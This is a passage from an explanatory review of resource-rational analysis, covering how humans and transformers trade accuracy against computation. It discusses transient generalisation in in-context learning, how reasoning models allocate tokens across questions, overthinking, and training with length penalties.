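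His main example is learning categories, such as which insects sting. An ideal Bayesian would consider every way of grouping the insects seen so far, but even ten insects can be grouped in more than 100,000 ways. A particle filter takes less computation because it keeps and updates only a few groupings, chosen at random in proportion to their probability. The psychologist Adam Sanborn and colleagues found that people behave most like a filter that keeps just one grouping. Such a filter reproduces two ways people depart from the ideal. Their answers depend on the order in which they see the objects, and they choose a hypothesis about as often as it is likely to be true, instead of always choosing the likeliest.

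Icard then simulated these filters and found a new mismatch. When computation carried no penalty, a filter with ten groupings did better than one with fewer. But keeping a second grouping raised the payoff by only 1–2% of the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong answer, so keeping one is optimal if the penalty for the second is larger than that. A filter that always kept the single most probable grouping also did slightly better than one that chose at random. Icard suggested that the brain is naturally noisy and that suppressing the noise would take more resources than the 2–3% gain would justify.

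Researchers inferred both costs from the mismatches they explain, so the costs provide little support for the theory as yet. Fleig-Goldstein accepts this, says the costs must improve predictions in other tasks, and leaves that test to future research. When Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody found it, because this time Newton's law was at fault. Fleig-Goldstein includes a failure of optimality among the possible causes of a mismatch, but researchers will discover such a failure only if they look for independent evidence of each proposed cost and take the result seriously when they find none.

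### Finding the best procedure

Another difficulty is that the best method for solving a problem can be harder to find than the solution. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people rarely have to search for the best method while deciding, because most of that search has already happened through evolution, learning and childhood development. They also offer a weaker standard, which defines the best method as the one that performs best on average across the environments consistent with a person's limited experience.

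This is a reasonable answer for someone who has driven to the airport hundreds of times, but it is less convincing for a new kind of problem. Evolution and learning are also limited searches, and transformers trained on parity show that a search can miss a good procedure that exists. Lieder and Griffiths do not expect people's procedures to be perfectly resource-rational, so applying the theory requires measuring how close they come.

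In *Rational representations of uncertainty*, Davis criticises how researchers usually choose the candidate procedures. They often begin with the ideal Bayesian answer and consider only methods for approximating it, especially sampling. But for many common problems, even approximating that answer to a fixed accuracy is intractable, and in some cases a simple non-Bayesian rule does better with the same resources. Davis uses the example of predicting where a shopper in a mall will walk next. A Bayesian infers the shopper's goal from the steps so far, but guessing that the shopper will keep going in the same direction takes almost no effort and may be good enough.

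Davis also argues that researchers should optimise how the mind represents a problem together with the procedure it uses. Multiplying 4,817 by 6,293 is much harder in Roman numerals than in ordinary digits, so the effort a calculation takes depends on the notation.

The resource-rational formula does not require agents to approximate Bayesian reasoning. The rule for choosing bets, for example, ignores most of the payoffs. In *Bayes, Bounds, and Rational Analysis* (2018), Icard asks when approximately Bayesian agents would be rational once computation has a cost, using costs inspired by thermodynamics. On this approach, Bayesian reasoning has to be derived from the costs instead of assumed. Davis's criticism therefore applies more to common practice than to the theory. But adding candidates makes the optimum harder to calculate and can change the prediction a great deal, as the driver's stopping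 rule did.

### When the reasoner is a machine

Researchers can measure much about a language model that psychologists have to guess about people. They can measure the operations and memory that each token requires and look up the price. They can also run the same model on the same question thousands of times, cut off its written reasoning at different lengths, and record how accuracy changes. In the airport example, this would mean measuring the accuracy and cost of each number of samples before making any prediction.

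Even with a complete list of the multiplications inside a network, researchers still don't know the full set of procedures the model can carry out, such as whether it can check an answer or recognise a hopeless approach. Resource-rational analysis applies more naturally to the length of the model's written working or the number of calls it makes to a tool, and explains little about an immediate answer.

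The larger problem is that a model can be given the cost of thinking without having adapted to it. A person who thinks for too long loses time for other things, but a model loses nothing unless its training included a penalty. If developers reward only correct answers, the best policy during training is to keep thinking for as long as accuracy improves at all. A driver trained this way and allowed 25 samples would use all of them and reach an accuracy of 0.693. At 0.012 per sample, the total cost would be 0.30, leaving a value of 0.393, which is worse than tossing a coin. Using all 25 samples would be optimal for the training objective but a poor use of resources for whoever pays for them.

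Lewis and colleagues distinguish the environment to which an agent has adapted from the one in which researchers test it, and this distinction therefore also applies to the penalty for each sample. Suppose the penalty was 0.012 per sample in training but is now 0.02 for a user. The theory predicts that the model will take three samples, although one would be better for the user. The model could adjust only if it had learned to respond to different penalties and had some indication of the current one, such as an instruction to be brief.

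For a model, λ should therefore be the penalty that training imposed, which the developer can read from the training code. If there was no explicit penalty, a length limit may still have penalised long answers by cutting them off before they earned a reward. Either way, researchers can set λ before they look at the model's behaviour. They could then train copies of a model with different penalties and predict how much a higher penalty will shorten answers to easy and hard questions. This is a much stricter test than choosing λ afterwards to fit one model.

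## Simplicity and accuracy during training

According to the log-loss argument, a network trained on a fixed set of tasks should eventually make the best forecasts for exactly those tasks, but many networks learn something more general first. Suppose the two kinds of coin in the earlier bag, which land heads 80% and 20% of the time, came from a mint that makes every bias equally often. After three heads and a tail, a memorising predictor, which has learned what is in the bag, gives heads a probability of 0.765. A generalising predictor, which has learned only the mint's distribution of biases, gives 0.667. The memorising predictor does better on coins from the bag. But if a new coin from the mint lands heads 60 times in 100 flips, the memorising predictor gives heads a probability of 80% on the next flip, while the generalising predictor gives 60%.

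Networks trained on a moderate number of tasks tend to behave like the generalising predictor at first and the memorising one later, a pattern known as transient generalisation. With enough tasks, they keep generalising until training ends. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both patterns with one formula. They apply Anderson's rational analysis to training, treating it as a Bayesian choice between the two predictors by a learner that uses data inefficiently and prefers simplicity.

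### Two predictors for three tasks

The experiments used small transformers trained on three kinds of task. In each, the memorising predictor gives the exact Bayesian answer for someone who knows the training tasks, and the generalising predictor gives the exact Bayesian answer for someone who knows only the distribution those tasks came from.

| Task | What the network predicts | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
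|---|---|---|---|
| Urns | The colour of the next ball from an urn, given earlier draws | Averages the training urns, weighted by how well each explains the draws | Adds one to the count of each colour and uses the resulting proportions |
| Linear regression | The next output of a hidden linear rule, given noisy examples | Averages the training rules, weighted by how well each fits the examples | Ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the coefficients towards zero |
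| Classification | The label of a noisy copy of an item seen earlier in the sequence | Compares the copy with the training items and ignores the sequence | Copies the labels of the most similar items in the sequence |

The number of training tasks ranged from 4 to 4,096, and most runs lasted 100,000 steps. Wurgaft and colleagues placed each network on a scale from 0, where it matches the generalising predictor, to 1, where it matches the memorising one:

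position = ½ + (distance to generalising − distance to memorising) / (2 × distance between the two).

In all three settings, more training tasks moved networks towards 0. At intermediate numbers of tasks, more training moved them towards 1.

### From Bayes' rule to a formula

Bayes' rule works for predictors as it does for coins. The log probability that a predictor gives to the training data is minus its total log loss. If a learner made full use of N training sequences, the log odds of memorising against generalising would therefore be

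N · ΔL + log of the prior odds,

where ΔL is the generalising predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorising predictor's.

The first assumption, power-law learning, describes how inefficiently real networks learn from their data. After n steps, a network's loss exceeds its eventual floor by about A/n^α, so each step reduces the loss by less than the one before. Adding up this excess over N steps gives A · N^(1−α)/(1−α). Wurgaft and colleagues divide that by the predictor's average loss to get an effective number of sequences, γN^(1−α). With α = 0.5, 10,000 steps supply 100γ sequences' worth of evidence, and 40,000 steps supply only 200γ. The division is the loosest step in the derivation, because Wurgaft and colleagues treat γ as a constant even though it includes the average loss, which depends on the predictor and the number of tasks.

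Simplicity bias is the other assumption. It gives each predictor a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K^β), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that carries it out. With β = 1, this is the weighting that Solomonoff induction uses. Putting the pieces together,

log odds = γN^(1−α) · ΔL − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β),

with K_M for the memorising predictor and K_G for the generalising one. The network's forecast should then be a weighted average of the two predictors' forecasts, with weight 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)) on memorising.

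No program can compute K in general, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it by compression. They wrote each predictor in Python, bundled the code with any data it needed, compressed the bundle with four standard compressors, and used the smallest resulting size as the estimate. In the urn task, the memorising predictor's bundle includes a table of every training urn, so it grows with the number of tasks, while the generalising predictor's bundle stays the same size.

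Suppose the complexity term is 20, γΔL is 0.1 and α is 0.5. The log odds are then 0.1√N − 20. At 10,000 steps they are −10, and memorising has a weight below one in 20,000. The crossover comes at 40,000 steps, and between 36,100 and 44,100 steps the weight on memorising climbs from 27% to 73%. In general the crossover is at

N\* = (complexity term / γΔL)^(1/(1−α)).

With α = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so either doubling the complexity term to 40 or halving the loss gap quadruples the training needed, to 160,000 steps.

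The effect of doubling the number of tasks depends on β. If β is also 0.5 and the generalising program is negligibly short, doubling the table's length multiplies the complexity term by only 1.41, which doubles the crossover time. But extra tasks also make the training set more like the distribution it came from, which shrinks the loss gap. If the gap halves too, the crossover time increases eightfold overall. A network trained on enough tasks could therefore seem to generalise permanently only because training stopped before the crossover.

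### How well the formula fits

That leaves three numbers to fit. α sets how fast learning slows down, β how heavily complexity counts, and γ the overall strength of the evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them separately for 72 combinations of task, network width, sequence length and number of dimensions, each covering 11 training runs, using 80% of the training checkpoints. The formula's forecasts matched the networks' with a mean R² of 0.97 in regression, a mean agreement of 0.92 in classification and a mean rank correlation of 0.97 in the urn task.

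These figures somewhat overstate the formula's success. The two predictors often give similar answers, especially after many examples, so a wrong weight may barely affect the forecast. The weights are more informative, and they correlated at 0.98 or above with the networks' positions on the scale from 0 to 1. The held-out checkpoints came from the same grid as the fitted ones, so predicting them is mostly interpolation. The formula also applies only after an initial period of training, because an untrained network resembles neither predictor.

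All three parameters seem necessary. Without β, the formula penalised complexity far too heavily, and without α, it predicted memorising much too soon.

The crossover time is a harder test when there are more tasks and memorising takes much longer. Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks on 256 urns for 2 million steps and on 512 urns for 10 million. Crossover times grew faster than the number of urns, as predicted, but in these two longest runs the switch to memorising came later than the formula predicted. They also report that behaviour changes fastest near the crossover, but this adds little because they measured it on S-shaped curves fitted to each run, which are steepest in the middle whatever the data.

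Some networks stopped partway to memorising and stayed there, which is inconsistent with the formula. Gradually lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, sometimes fixed this. In one regression experiment, it worked after 500 warm-up steps but failed after 5,000.

Wider networks memorised more, and the fitted β fell exponentially with width. Because each width had its own β, the formula described this effect but did not predict it. A worse problem appeared in the classification task with 16 dimensions, where networks readily memorised a few items although the two programs were about equally long and had nearly the same loss. Wurgaft and colleagues repaired the fit by multiplying the generalising program's code size by five in those conditions. They chose this factor after the fact and describe it as a limitation of their complexity measure.

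### Is the generalising solution "non-Bayesian"?

The dispute goes back to Raventós, Paul and colleagues' *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). Their networks behaved like the memorising predictor with up to about 64 training tasks, then began to depart from it. Extra data moved the network towards memorising when the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, and towards ridge regression when it was above. Because the network did well on new tasks by failing to minimise its training loss, they concluded that Bayesian inference on the training distribution could not fully explain in-context learning.

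Wurgaft and colleagues reply that whether a forecast is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. For example, someone who knows the bag would be wrong to answer 0.667 for a coin, but that answer is exactly right for someone who knows only the mint. They also argue that choosing the generalising predictor can itself be Bayes-optimal if the learner's prior favours short programs.

Both claims are correct. Raventós and colleagues had a specific prior in mind, and their networks did depart from it. Every network is Bayesian under some prior, so the reply is informative only because compression partly determines the prior over predictors in advance.

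Researchers also disagree about whether networks above the threshold would eventually memorise. Wurgaft and colleagues found that with 256 or 512 regression tasks, networks moved closer to both predictors during 100,000 steps, but approached the memorising one faster. They take this to refute the claim that networks above the threshold never memorise. The result shows that measuring only the distance from ridge regression can mislead, but it doesn't settle what happens with tens of thousands of tasks. In a smaller network, Raventós and colleagues found that beyond roughly 2,900 tasks the learning curves looked like those for unlimited tasks, even over 2 million steps. Such a network may never memorise, or may do so only after much longer training.

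### Two related accounts

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, reached a similar trade-off from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the parameters do the same thing. For a Bayesian learner with n samples,

log odds of memorising ≈ n · Δℓ − log n · Δλ,

where Δℓ is the loss that memorising saves and Δλ is its extra complexity. They measure complexity by how much the loss rises when small random changes disturb the trained weights. A solution that tolerates such changes counts as simple.

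The two formulas differ in how far the crossover moves when the complexity gap doubles. If Δλ/Δℓ is 2,000, Carroll and colleagues' formula puts the crossover at about 19,800 samples. Doubling the complexity gap moves it to about 42,600, a little over twice as many, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues' formula with α = 0.5 requires four times as many. Nobody has run this comparison, and Carroll and colleagues used their formula only for qualitative predictions, since networks do not train by Bayesian inference.

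Unlike compressed Python, their measure reflects the architecture, but they can apply it only to a network that already exists. In their transformers, the complexity of the memorising solution rose with the number of tasks and overtook that of ridge regression around where transient generalisation began. It then levelled off above 32 tasks, which surprised them and may mean that the networks had memorised incompletely. Like the other formula, theirs implies that networks always memorise eventually. But their networks trained on 362 or more tasks never switched from ridge regression to memorising, a result they leave unexplained.

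In *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024) instead study the simplicity of the rule that a trained network infers from its prompt. They point out that a network's total log loss over a sequence equals the number of bits needed to transmit the sequence when each item is coded using the forecast made from earlier ones. A low total requires good forecasts after only a few examples, which favours simple rules. To test this, they trained identical networks either to predict new examples or to reproduce examples already in the prompt. The networks trained to reproduce examples fitted needlessly complicated curves when data were scarce, but the difference between the two groups disappeared with more data.

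They also criticise Bayesian accounts for inventing priors after the fact, and suggest that the networks of Raventós and colleagues may have lacked the capacity to store so many tasks. Consistent with this suggestion, Raventós and colleagues found that larger networks needed more tasks before they generalised. But limited capacity cannot explain transient generalisation, because a network that memorises later in training evidently had enough capacity to do so.

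### Challenges from 2026

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains. The transformers had four candidate strategies, since they could memorise or generalise, and could do either using the frequencies of single symbols or of neighbouring pairs. By tracing which parts of the network affected its output, Gibson and colleagues found a separate circuit for each strategy.

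They explain the boundary between memorising and generalising as a race between two circuits. The circuit that generalises from pairs takes about the same time to form however many chains there are. With few chains, the memorising circuit forms first and the network doesn't learn to generalise in this way. This explanation doesn't directly involve a preference for simplicity.

With more chains, the network generalised from pairs before memorising, and the delay grew as 1/(K\* − K)², where K is the number of chains and K\* is a fixed limit. If the limit were 1,000, the delay would be 25 times as long with 900 chains as with 500, and 2,500 times as long with 990. Gibson and colleagues hypothesise that above the limit the network never memorises, because it cannot reliably encode and retrieve the chains. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula has no such limit, because it gives a finite crossover time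 whenever memorising lowers the loss at all. A hard limit would instead fit bounded optimality, since the memorising program would no longer run on the machine.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, give an account without the competition. They analysed kernel machines, which learn by combining a fixed set of features, on the regression task. They wrote the memorising predictor as a sum of polynomial terms and showed that the machine learns these in order of degree. It starts from the average training task, then learns terms that estimate the hidden rule from products of inputs and outputs in the prompt, which approximates ridge regression. Only later terms move the estimate towards particular training tasks. On this account, the machine generalises while it is still underfitting, before it memorises. The theory calculates the learning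 curves from the data and the kernel, with no parameters fitted to a training run.

The later terms depend on how the set of training tasks differs from a bell curve, so removing those differences should delay memorising. To test this, Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks and varied the set's kurtosis, which measures how far its tails depart from a bell curve's. With ordinary random tasks, the network generalised and then memorised. It began memorising later when kurtosis was reduced to 30% of its usual size, and it generalised throughout training when kurtosis was zero.

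The compression formula doesn't easily explain this result. Every set contained 256 tasks, so a table of any set should take up about the same space, and the memorising predictor's loss was also nearly the same across sets. The formula should therefore give similar crossover times. Nobody has fitted it to these runs, and a complexity measure suited to transformers might rate the finer details of a task set as hard to learn. As it stands, though, counting the bits in a table leaves out something that matters. Turnbull and Simon's own theory covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs, and they leave natural language to future work.

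The evidence for a mixture of two predictors also comes only from prompts based on training tasks. Aswadi and colleagues confirmed both transient generalisation and the effect of task numbers in networks' implied beliefs. But when they gave a network trained on eight regression tasks an unfamiliar prompt, its implied beliefs matched neither predictor. They could not tell whether the network or their method was responsible.

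We cannot yet use the formula to calculate a number for a language model, because nobody knows what the candidate predictors are for web text. Wurgaft and colleagues' transformers had an internal width of only 64, and their two candidate predictors are easy to write down.

### A prior or a price?

The formula subtracts complexity from accuracy, so it could be Bayes' rule with a prior for simplicity or a resource-rational trade-off. A prior counts once, so enough data always outweighs it, whereas a resource-rational penalty can apply to every forecast, like the penalty for each sample in the airport example. If memorising improved each forecast by 0.01 but added a penalty of 0.02 each time, no amount of training would make it worthwhile. Transient generalisation therefore fits a prior, or a one-off penalty for learning the solution, better than a recurring penalty.

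The gradual change from one predictor to the other also looks like Bayesian averaging, since a learner that always used the single best trade-off would switch abruptly. The gradual change is weaker evidence, though, because training changes the weights in small steps and almost any theory would predict intermediate behavior.

Plain computational Bayesianism predicts only the memorising solution. This correctly describes where training ends when there are few tasks, but doesn't explain why networks generalise earlier in training. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this with a prior over predictors, so most of the credit goes to a Bayesian account of training. Rational analysis contributed the method of adding constraints to an ideal learner. The rate of learning comes from measurements of neural networks, not from either theory.

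Resource-rational analysis would have a stronger claim if the complexity term were a measured demand on the network's resources. The fitted β stands in for that measurement, and researchers could test it using its trend with network width. They could extrapolate β to a width they have not yet trained, hold α and γ fixed, and predict the crossover time before starting the run.

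## How reasoning models spend their computation

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out its working before answering. Resource-rational analysis predicts how many reasoning tokens the model should use on each question, given how its accuracy improves with longer reasoning and what resources each token requires.

Suppose a model has a 1 − e^(−n/k) chance of a right answer after n thousand reasoning tokens. Here k measures difficulty, since the chance reaches 63% after k thousand tokens. A right answer is worth v points, and each thousand tokens costs c points. The next thousand tokens then add about (v/k) · e^(−n/k) points, and the model should stop when this gain falls to c. That happens at

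n = k · ln(v/(ck)),

and if v is below ck, the model should not start at all. With c at 0.02, the best lengths are as follows.

| Tokens needed for a 63% chance | Best length if worth one point | Best length if worth two points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,900 | 4,600 |
| 10,000 | 16,100 | 23,000 |
| 25,000 | 17,300 | 34,700 |
| 40,000 | 8,900 | 36,700 |
| 60,000 | 0 | 30,600 |

A reasoning model should use more tokens on harder questions, but only up to a level of difficulty beyond which it should give up early. Higher stakes justify using more tokens and raise that level.

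If several questions share a token budget, the last thousand tokens should add the same number of points to each, because otherwise the model could score higher by moving tokens from one question to another. If two questions from the table's second row share 30,000 tokens and one is worth twice as much as the other, the best split is 18,500 tokens for the more valuable question and 11,500 for the other.

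These calculations assume that the model can't check whether its answer is right. A model that can check should stop as soon as it finds a right answer, and should treat a long run of failures as a sign that the question is harder than it looked.

### More tokens for harder questions

Models write more on harder questions. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of mixed reasoning tasks, found that token use grows roughly exponentially with difficulty in nearly every model. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people and six models both took longer to compare two posts for content moderation when the posts were about equally offensive.

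This is weak evidence for resource rationality. Someone searching a house for their keys takes longer when the keys are in the last room, even if they never consider whether the search is worth the time. A better test is whether models give up on questions they are unlikely to solve, and the evidence on this is mixed. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini puzzles of increasing complexity. As the puzzles got more complex, the models used more reasoning tokens at first and then fewer, although they were well below their token limits. The paper treats the fall as a limitation, but a resource-rational model would also use fewer tokens if it predicted failure. The two explanations differ on whether more tokens would have helped. In *OckBench* (2025), by contrast, OpenAI's reasoning models often kept writing at length on problems they rarely solved.

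### Testing pairs or eliminating them

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, examined whether models change their method as the number of variables in a puzzle grows. Each puzzle has 3 to 16 variables, two of which determine an outcome by a known rule, such as "both are on". The model sees the value of every variable and the outcome in several trials, and must identify the right pair. It can test one pair at a time against all the trials, or go through the trials one at a time and eliminate the pairs that don't fit. Testing requires keeping track of only one pair at a time, but the number of possible pairs rises from 3 with 3 variables to 120 with 16.

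They gave 3,000 of these puzzles to DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and to two versions of Qwen3-Next. With few variables, the models mostly tested pairs. As the number grew, they shifted towards elimination. The exceptions were XOR, the rule that exactly one of the two variables is on, and its opposite. For these rules the DeepSeek models shifted less, and the Qwen models almost always tested pairs. Hu and colleagues argue that elimination isn't worthwhile for XOR because a single trial rules out too little. They conclude that resource rationality emerges without any reward for saving computation.

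Hu and colleagues' explanation of XOR doesn't quite work. Suppose 8 of 16 variables are on in a trial. If the rule is "both are on", a positive outcome leaves only 28 of the 120 pairs, but the more common negative outcome leaves 92. Under XOR, the two outcomes leave 64 and 56. Averaged over all the pairs that could be correct, an XOR trial leaves 60 pairs and a "both are on" trial leaves 77, so XOR trials rule out more. XOR's disadvantage is that it makes elimination harder to track. A positive trial for "both are on" lets the model cross out eight individual variables, while an XOR trial never rules out any single variable, so the model has to keep a list of pairs. This extra tracking might justify testing pairs, but Hu and colleagues did not measure it.

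The general conclusion is also stronger than the evidence. The formula fitted to predict which method a model would use, based on the number of pairs, the number of trials and their interaction, had a pseudo-R² of 0.16. On the usual definition, this means its log loss was only 16% lower than that of a forecast that gave every puzzle the same probability of elimination. The number of pairs alone gives 0.147, so the number of trials adds almost nothing, even though it is central to the claim that models weigh how much each trial is worth.

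Another language model, Kimi K2, classified the methods and matched human labels on 86% of a sample. Random errors would weaken a real trend in the data, so the true relationship may be stronger. But if Kimi K2 tended to mislabel long answers as elimination, its errors could create a trend.

The biggest gap is that nobody measured which method uses the fewest tokens. The reasoning models were almost always right whatever the rule, so changing method could help them only by saving tokens. Researchers could instruct a model to use each method in turn on the same puzzles and find the number of variables at which elimination starts to use fewer tokens. If the model switched near that number when left to choose, that would be evidence of resource rationality. The existing results could instead mean that the models simply learned from human text that people check every case when there are few and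 look for shortcuts when there are many.

### One budget for a whole exam

*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the predictions about stakes and shared budgets. Its exams had 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with one limit on reasoning tokens for the whole exam. The models could see every question and its point value at the start, work in any order, and skip questions or return to them. Five open models and previews of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro took 50 exams of each length. The average correlations with the number of tokens used on a question were as follows.

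| Feature of the question | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models mostly started with the first question and used too many tokens on the early ones. In 20-question exams, the open models did substantial work on only 40% of the questions. DeepSeek-V4 Flash worked on an average of 4.5 questions in 10-question exams and 4.7 in 20-question exams. Difficulty mattered less as the budget got tighter. Fan and colleagues infer that the models were getting stuck on hard questions rather than setting aside tokens for them in advance.

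Working in order might still be sensible, since a model can't know in advance how many tokens each question will need. Fan and colleagues therefore compared the models' choices with the solution to a knapsack problem, in which someone chooses the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. The token budget is the capacity. A question's value is its points, and its weight is the number of tokens the same model used when it could use up to 40,960 on that question alone. A question that the model got wrong even then has a value of zero.

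If a model worked on six of ten questions, the overlap was the share of those six that were also among the six with the most points per token. In 10-question exams with random point values, the overlap averaged 59%, exactly what choosing at random would give. The overlap with the first questions in the exam was 76%. Models spent 32% of all reasoning tokens on questions they had failed when given them individually. The weights are noisy because they come from a single attempt at each question, so even an excellent planner would not reach 100%, but it should do better than chance.

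Ignoring point values can lower a model's score substantially. When the hardest questions were worth the least, the two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower on average if those questions came first instead of last.

When told to plan how to divide the budget, the models spread their effort more evenly but did not direct it towards valuable questions. In 20-question exams, the open models reached 54% of the questions with this instruction and 40% without it, while the correlation between tokens and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08. When each question had its own prompt and an equal share of the budget, every model scored higher than it had by dividing the budget itself in the 20-question exams, by 5 points on average. Some of that gain may come from not having twenty questions in one prompt. With five questions, the models' own division was slightly better on average than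 equal shares.

Models also have trouble when they must make the whole plan before starting. In Al Nazi and Roy Dipta's *TRIAGE* (2026), 20 models chose which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to give each. Their results fell substantially when the scoring enforced their own allocations. The budgeting errors persisted even when the set contained only problems the model had already solved, so overconfidence about what it could solve was not the only cause.

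### Questions that are harder than they look

A model can use more computation on a hard question only if it detects that the question is hard. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) used 60 graduate-level economics problems to separate actual difficulty from apparent difficulty. Each problem had a second version with an irrelevant but plausible passage added, typically about 37 words, that didn't change the right answer. Thirty-eight models answered both versions repeatedly.

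The passage cut accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, but the 17 models that reason by default used about 1% fewer reasoning tokens, with a margin of error of roughly 10%. The models also rated the misleading versions as slightly easier, by 0.18 on a ten-point scale, though that difference could be due to chance.

This result is compatible with resource-rational analysis, because a model that doesn't notice it has been misled has no reason to continue. But it limits what the theory can predict from accuracy alone. A researcher who estimated k in the earlier formula from the model's error rate would have predicted a change in length that did not happen. The models' own difficulty ratings would not have helped much, because they only weakly predicted which problems a model would get right. Accuracy was about the same for the easiest-rated quarter of problems as for the next quarter, and the misleading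 passage lowered accuracy most in the easiest-rated quarter.

### Thinking too long and giving up too early

Overthinking is reasoning that continues after it has stopped helping. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, which only wastes tokens, from harmful overthinking, in which a model reaches the right answer and then abandons it after further reasoning.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, tested six open models. They cut each piece of reasoning off at many points, had the model answer 16 times from each, and found the earliest point at which accuracy was highest. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after that point, and accuracy at the end was 9 percentage points lower than at the peak. On a set of mathematics problems, 79% of the tokens came after the peak,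 but accuracy fell by less than 2 points. On graduate-level science questions, it fell by 17 points.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the peak is the highest of many noisy measurements. Suppose a model always has a 50% chance of answering correctly, wherever its reasoning stops. If accuracy is measured from 16 answers at each of 32 stopping points, about the average number of points per piece of reasoning here, the highest measured accuracy would be around 75%. The model would seem to lose 25 percentage points by thinking too long, even though length made no difference. The error is much smaller on questions that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Identifying the peak also requires knowing the correct answer, so even a perfectly resource-rational model could not always stop there.

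Newer models also spend heavily on easy tasks. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) tested the effort settings of eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and three versions of GPT-5.6. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the average cost of such tasks on a software engineering benchmark rose from $0.27 to $1.24.

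Some of this extra computation is defensible. A user who selects high effort is in effect saying that avoiding mistakes matters more than saving tokens, and the model's first answer isn't guaranteed to be right. But when Sun and colleagues let models choose their own effort setting from the task description, the results were not consistently better than with settings chosen at random.

Models can also abandon a promising approach too soon. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites measurements from 2025 in which wrong answers had 225% more tokens and 418% more changes of approach than right ones, or about 1.6 times as many changes per token. These figures show that a model can spend too long on a question and still spend too little time on each approach. They don't establish that the models should have persisted, because hard questions may cause both the switching and the errors.

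*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared models with people on the same problems. On visual puzzles, the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones, while people's were shorter, as if people often gave up on puzzles they weren't going to solve. The results went in the same direction on a test of intuitive reasoning but were less clear on a test of relational reasoning. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the comparison of failed and successful attempts is between different models on the same puzzle.

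A sensible stopping rule can make failed attempts longer than successful ones, so longer failures don't by themselves show that models are less resource-rational than people. If a model stops when it finds a convincing answer or reaches 20,000 tokens, all its abandoned attempts will be 20,000 tokens long and its successes will be shorter. Whether 20,000 is too many depends on the chance of success after that point and on the penalty for using more tokens, which is zero if the model's training didn't penalize length.

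### Putting a price on tokens

Developers can supply the missing penalty during training. In an early example, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based the reward on the value of computation:

reward = log(probability of the right answer with the reasoning) − log(probability without it) − γ × length.

Suppose γ is 0.01 per token. Reasoning that raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 80% increases its log probability by 2.08, so it is worth up to 208 tokens. Raising the probability from 80% to 90% is worth only about 12 tokens. The model wrote four pieces of reasoning for each question, and the researchers trained it on those that scored above the average for that question.

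Training with a length penalty cut the output of Llama 3.1 8B to 146 tokens, compared with 215 for a similar method that rewarded only correct answers. Average accuracy was 63.5% with the penalty and 61.9% without it. Models trained with the penalty also varied their output length more between easy and hard questions, so they had learned more than to shorten every answer.

Because the reward is logarithmic, raising the probability from 1% to 10% adds 2.3 to it, while raising the probability from 50% to 100% adds only 0.69. Yet the second improvement produces far more right answers. A model trained on this reward should therefore work longer on nearly hopeless questions than is best for getting the most right answers per token.

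The penalty per unit of computation can also be set outside the model. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhai, Li and Xiao (2026) searched for the penalty at which average computation use exactly meets a budget, then trained a small classifier to predict the best amount of computation for each question at that penalty. Applying the same penalty to every question equalizes the marginal returns. With the same total computation, accuracy on a mathematics benchmark was up to 12.8% higher, in relative terms, than with uniform or rule-of-thumb allocation. The models were DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, which are all old by now.

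Li and Xu (2027), in *Value-Conditioned Proposal Acquisition for Test-Time Reasoning*, built a controller that decides after each sampled answer whether to stop, sample again or consult a specialist model. They prove that in any given situation a higher price can never make a more expensive step the best one. Let q₁ and c₁ be the chance of success and the cost of the best step at price λ₁, and q₂ and c₂ those of the best step at a higher price λ₂. Then

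q₁ − λ₁c₁ ≥ q₂ − λ₁c₂ and q₂ − λ₂c₂ ≥ q₁ − λ₂c₁.

Adding these inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(c₁ − c₂) ≥ 0, so c₂ is at most c₁. The proof assumes nothing about how accuracy improves with length, so the result is a useful test of any system said to weigh accuracy against computation. In their experiments, raising the penalty λ reduced calls and tokens on every task.

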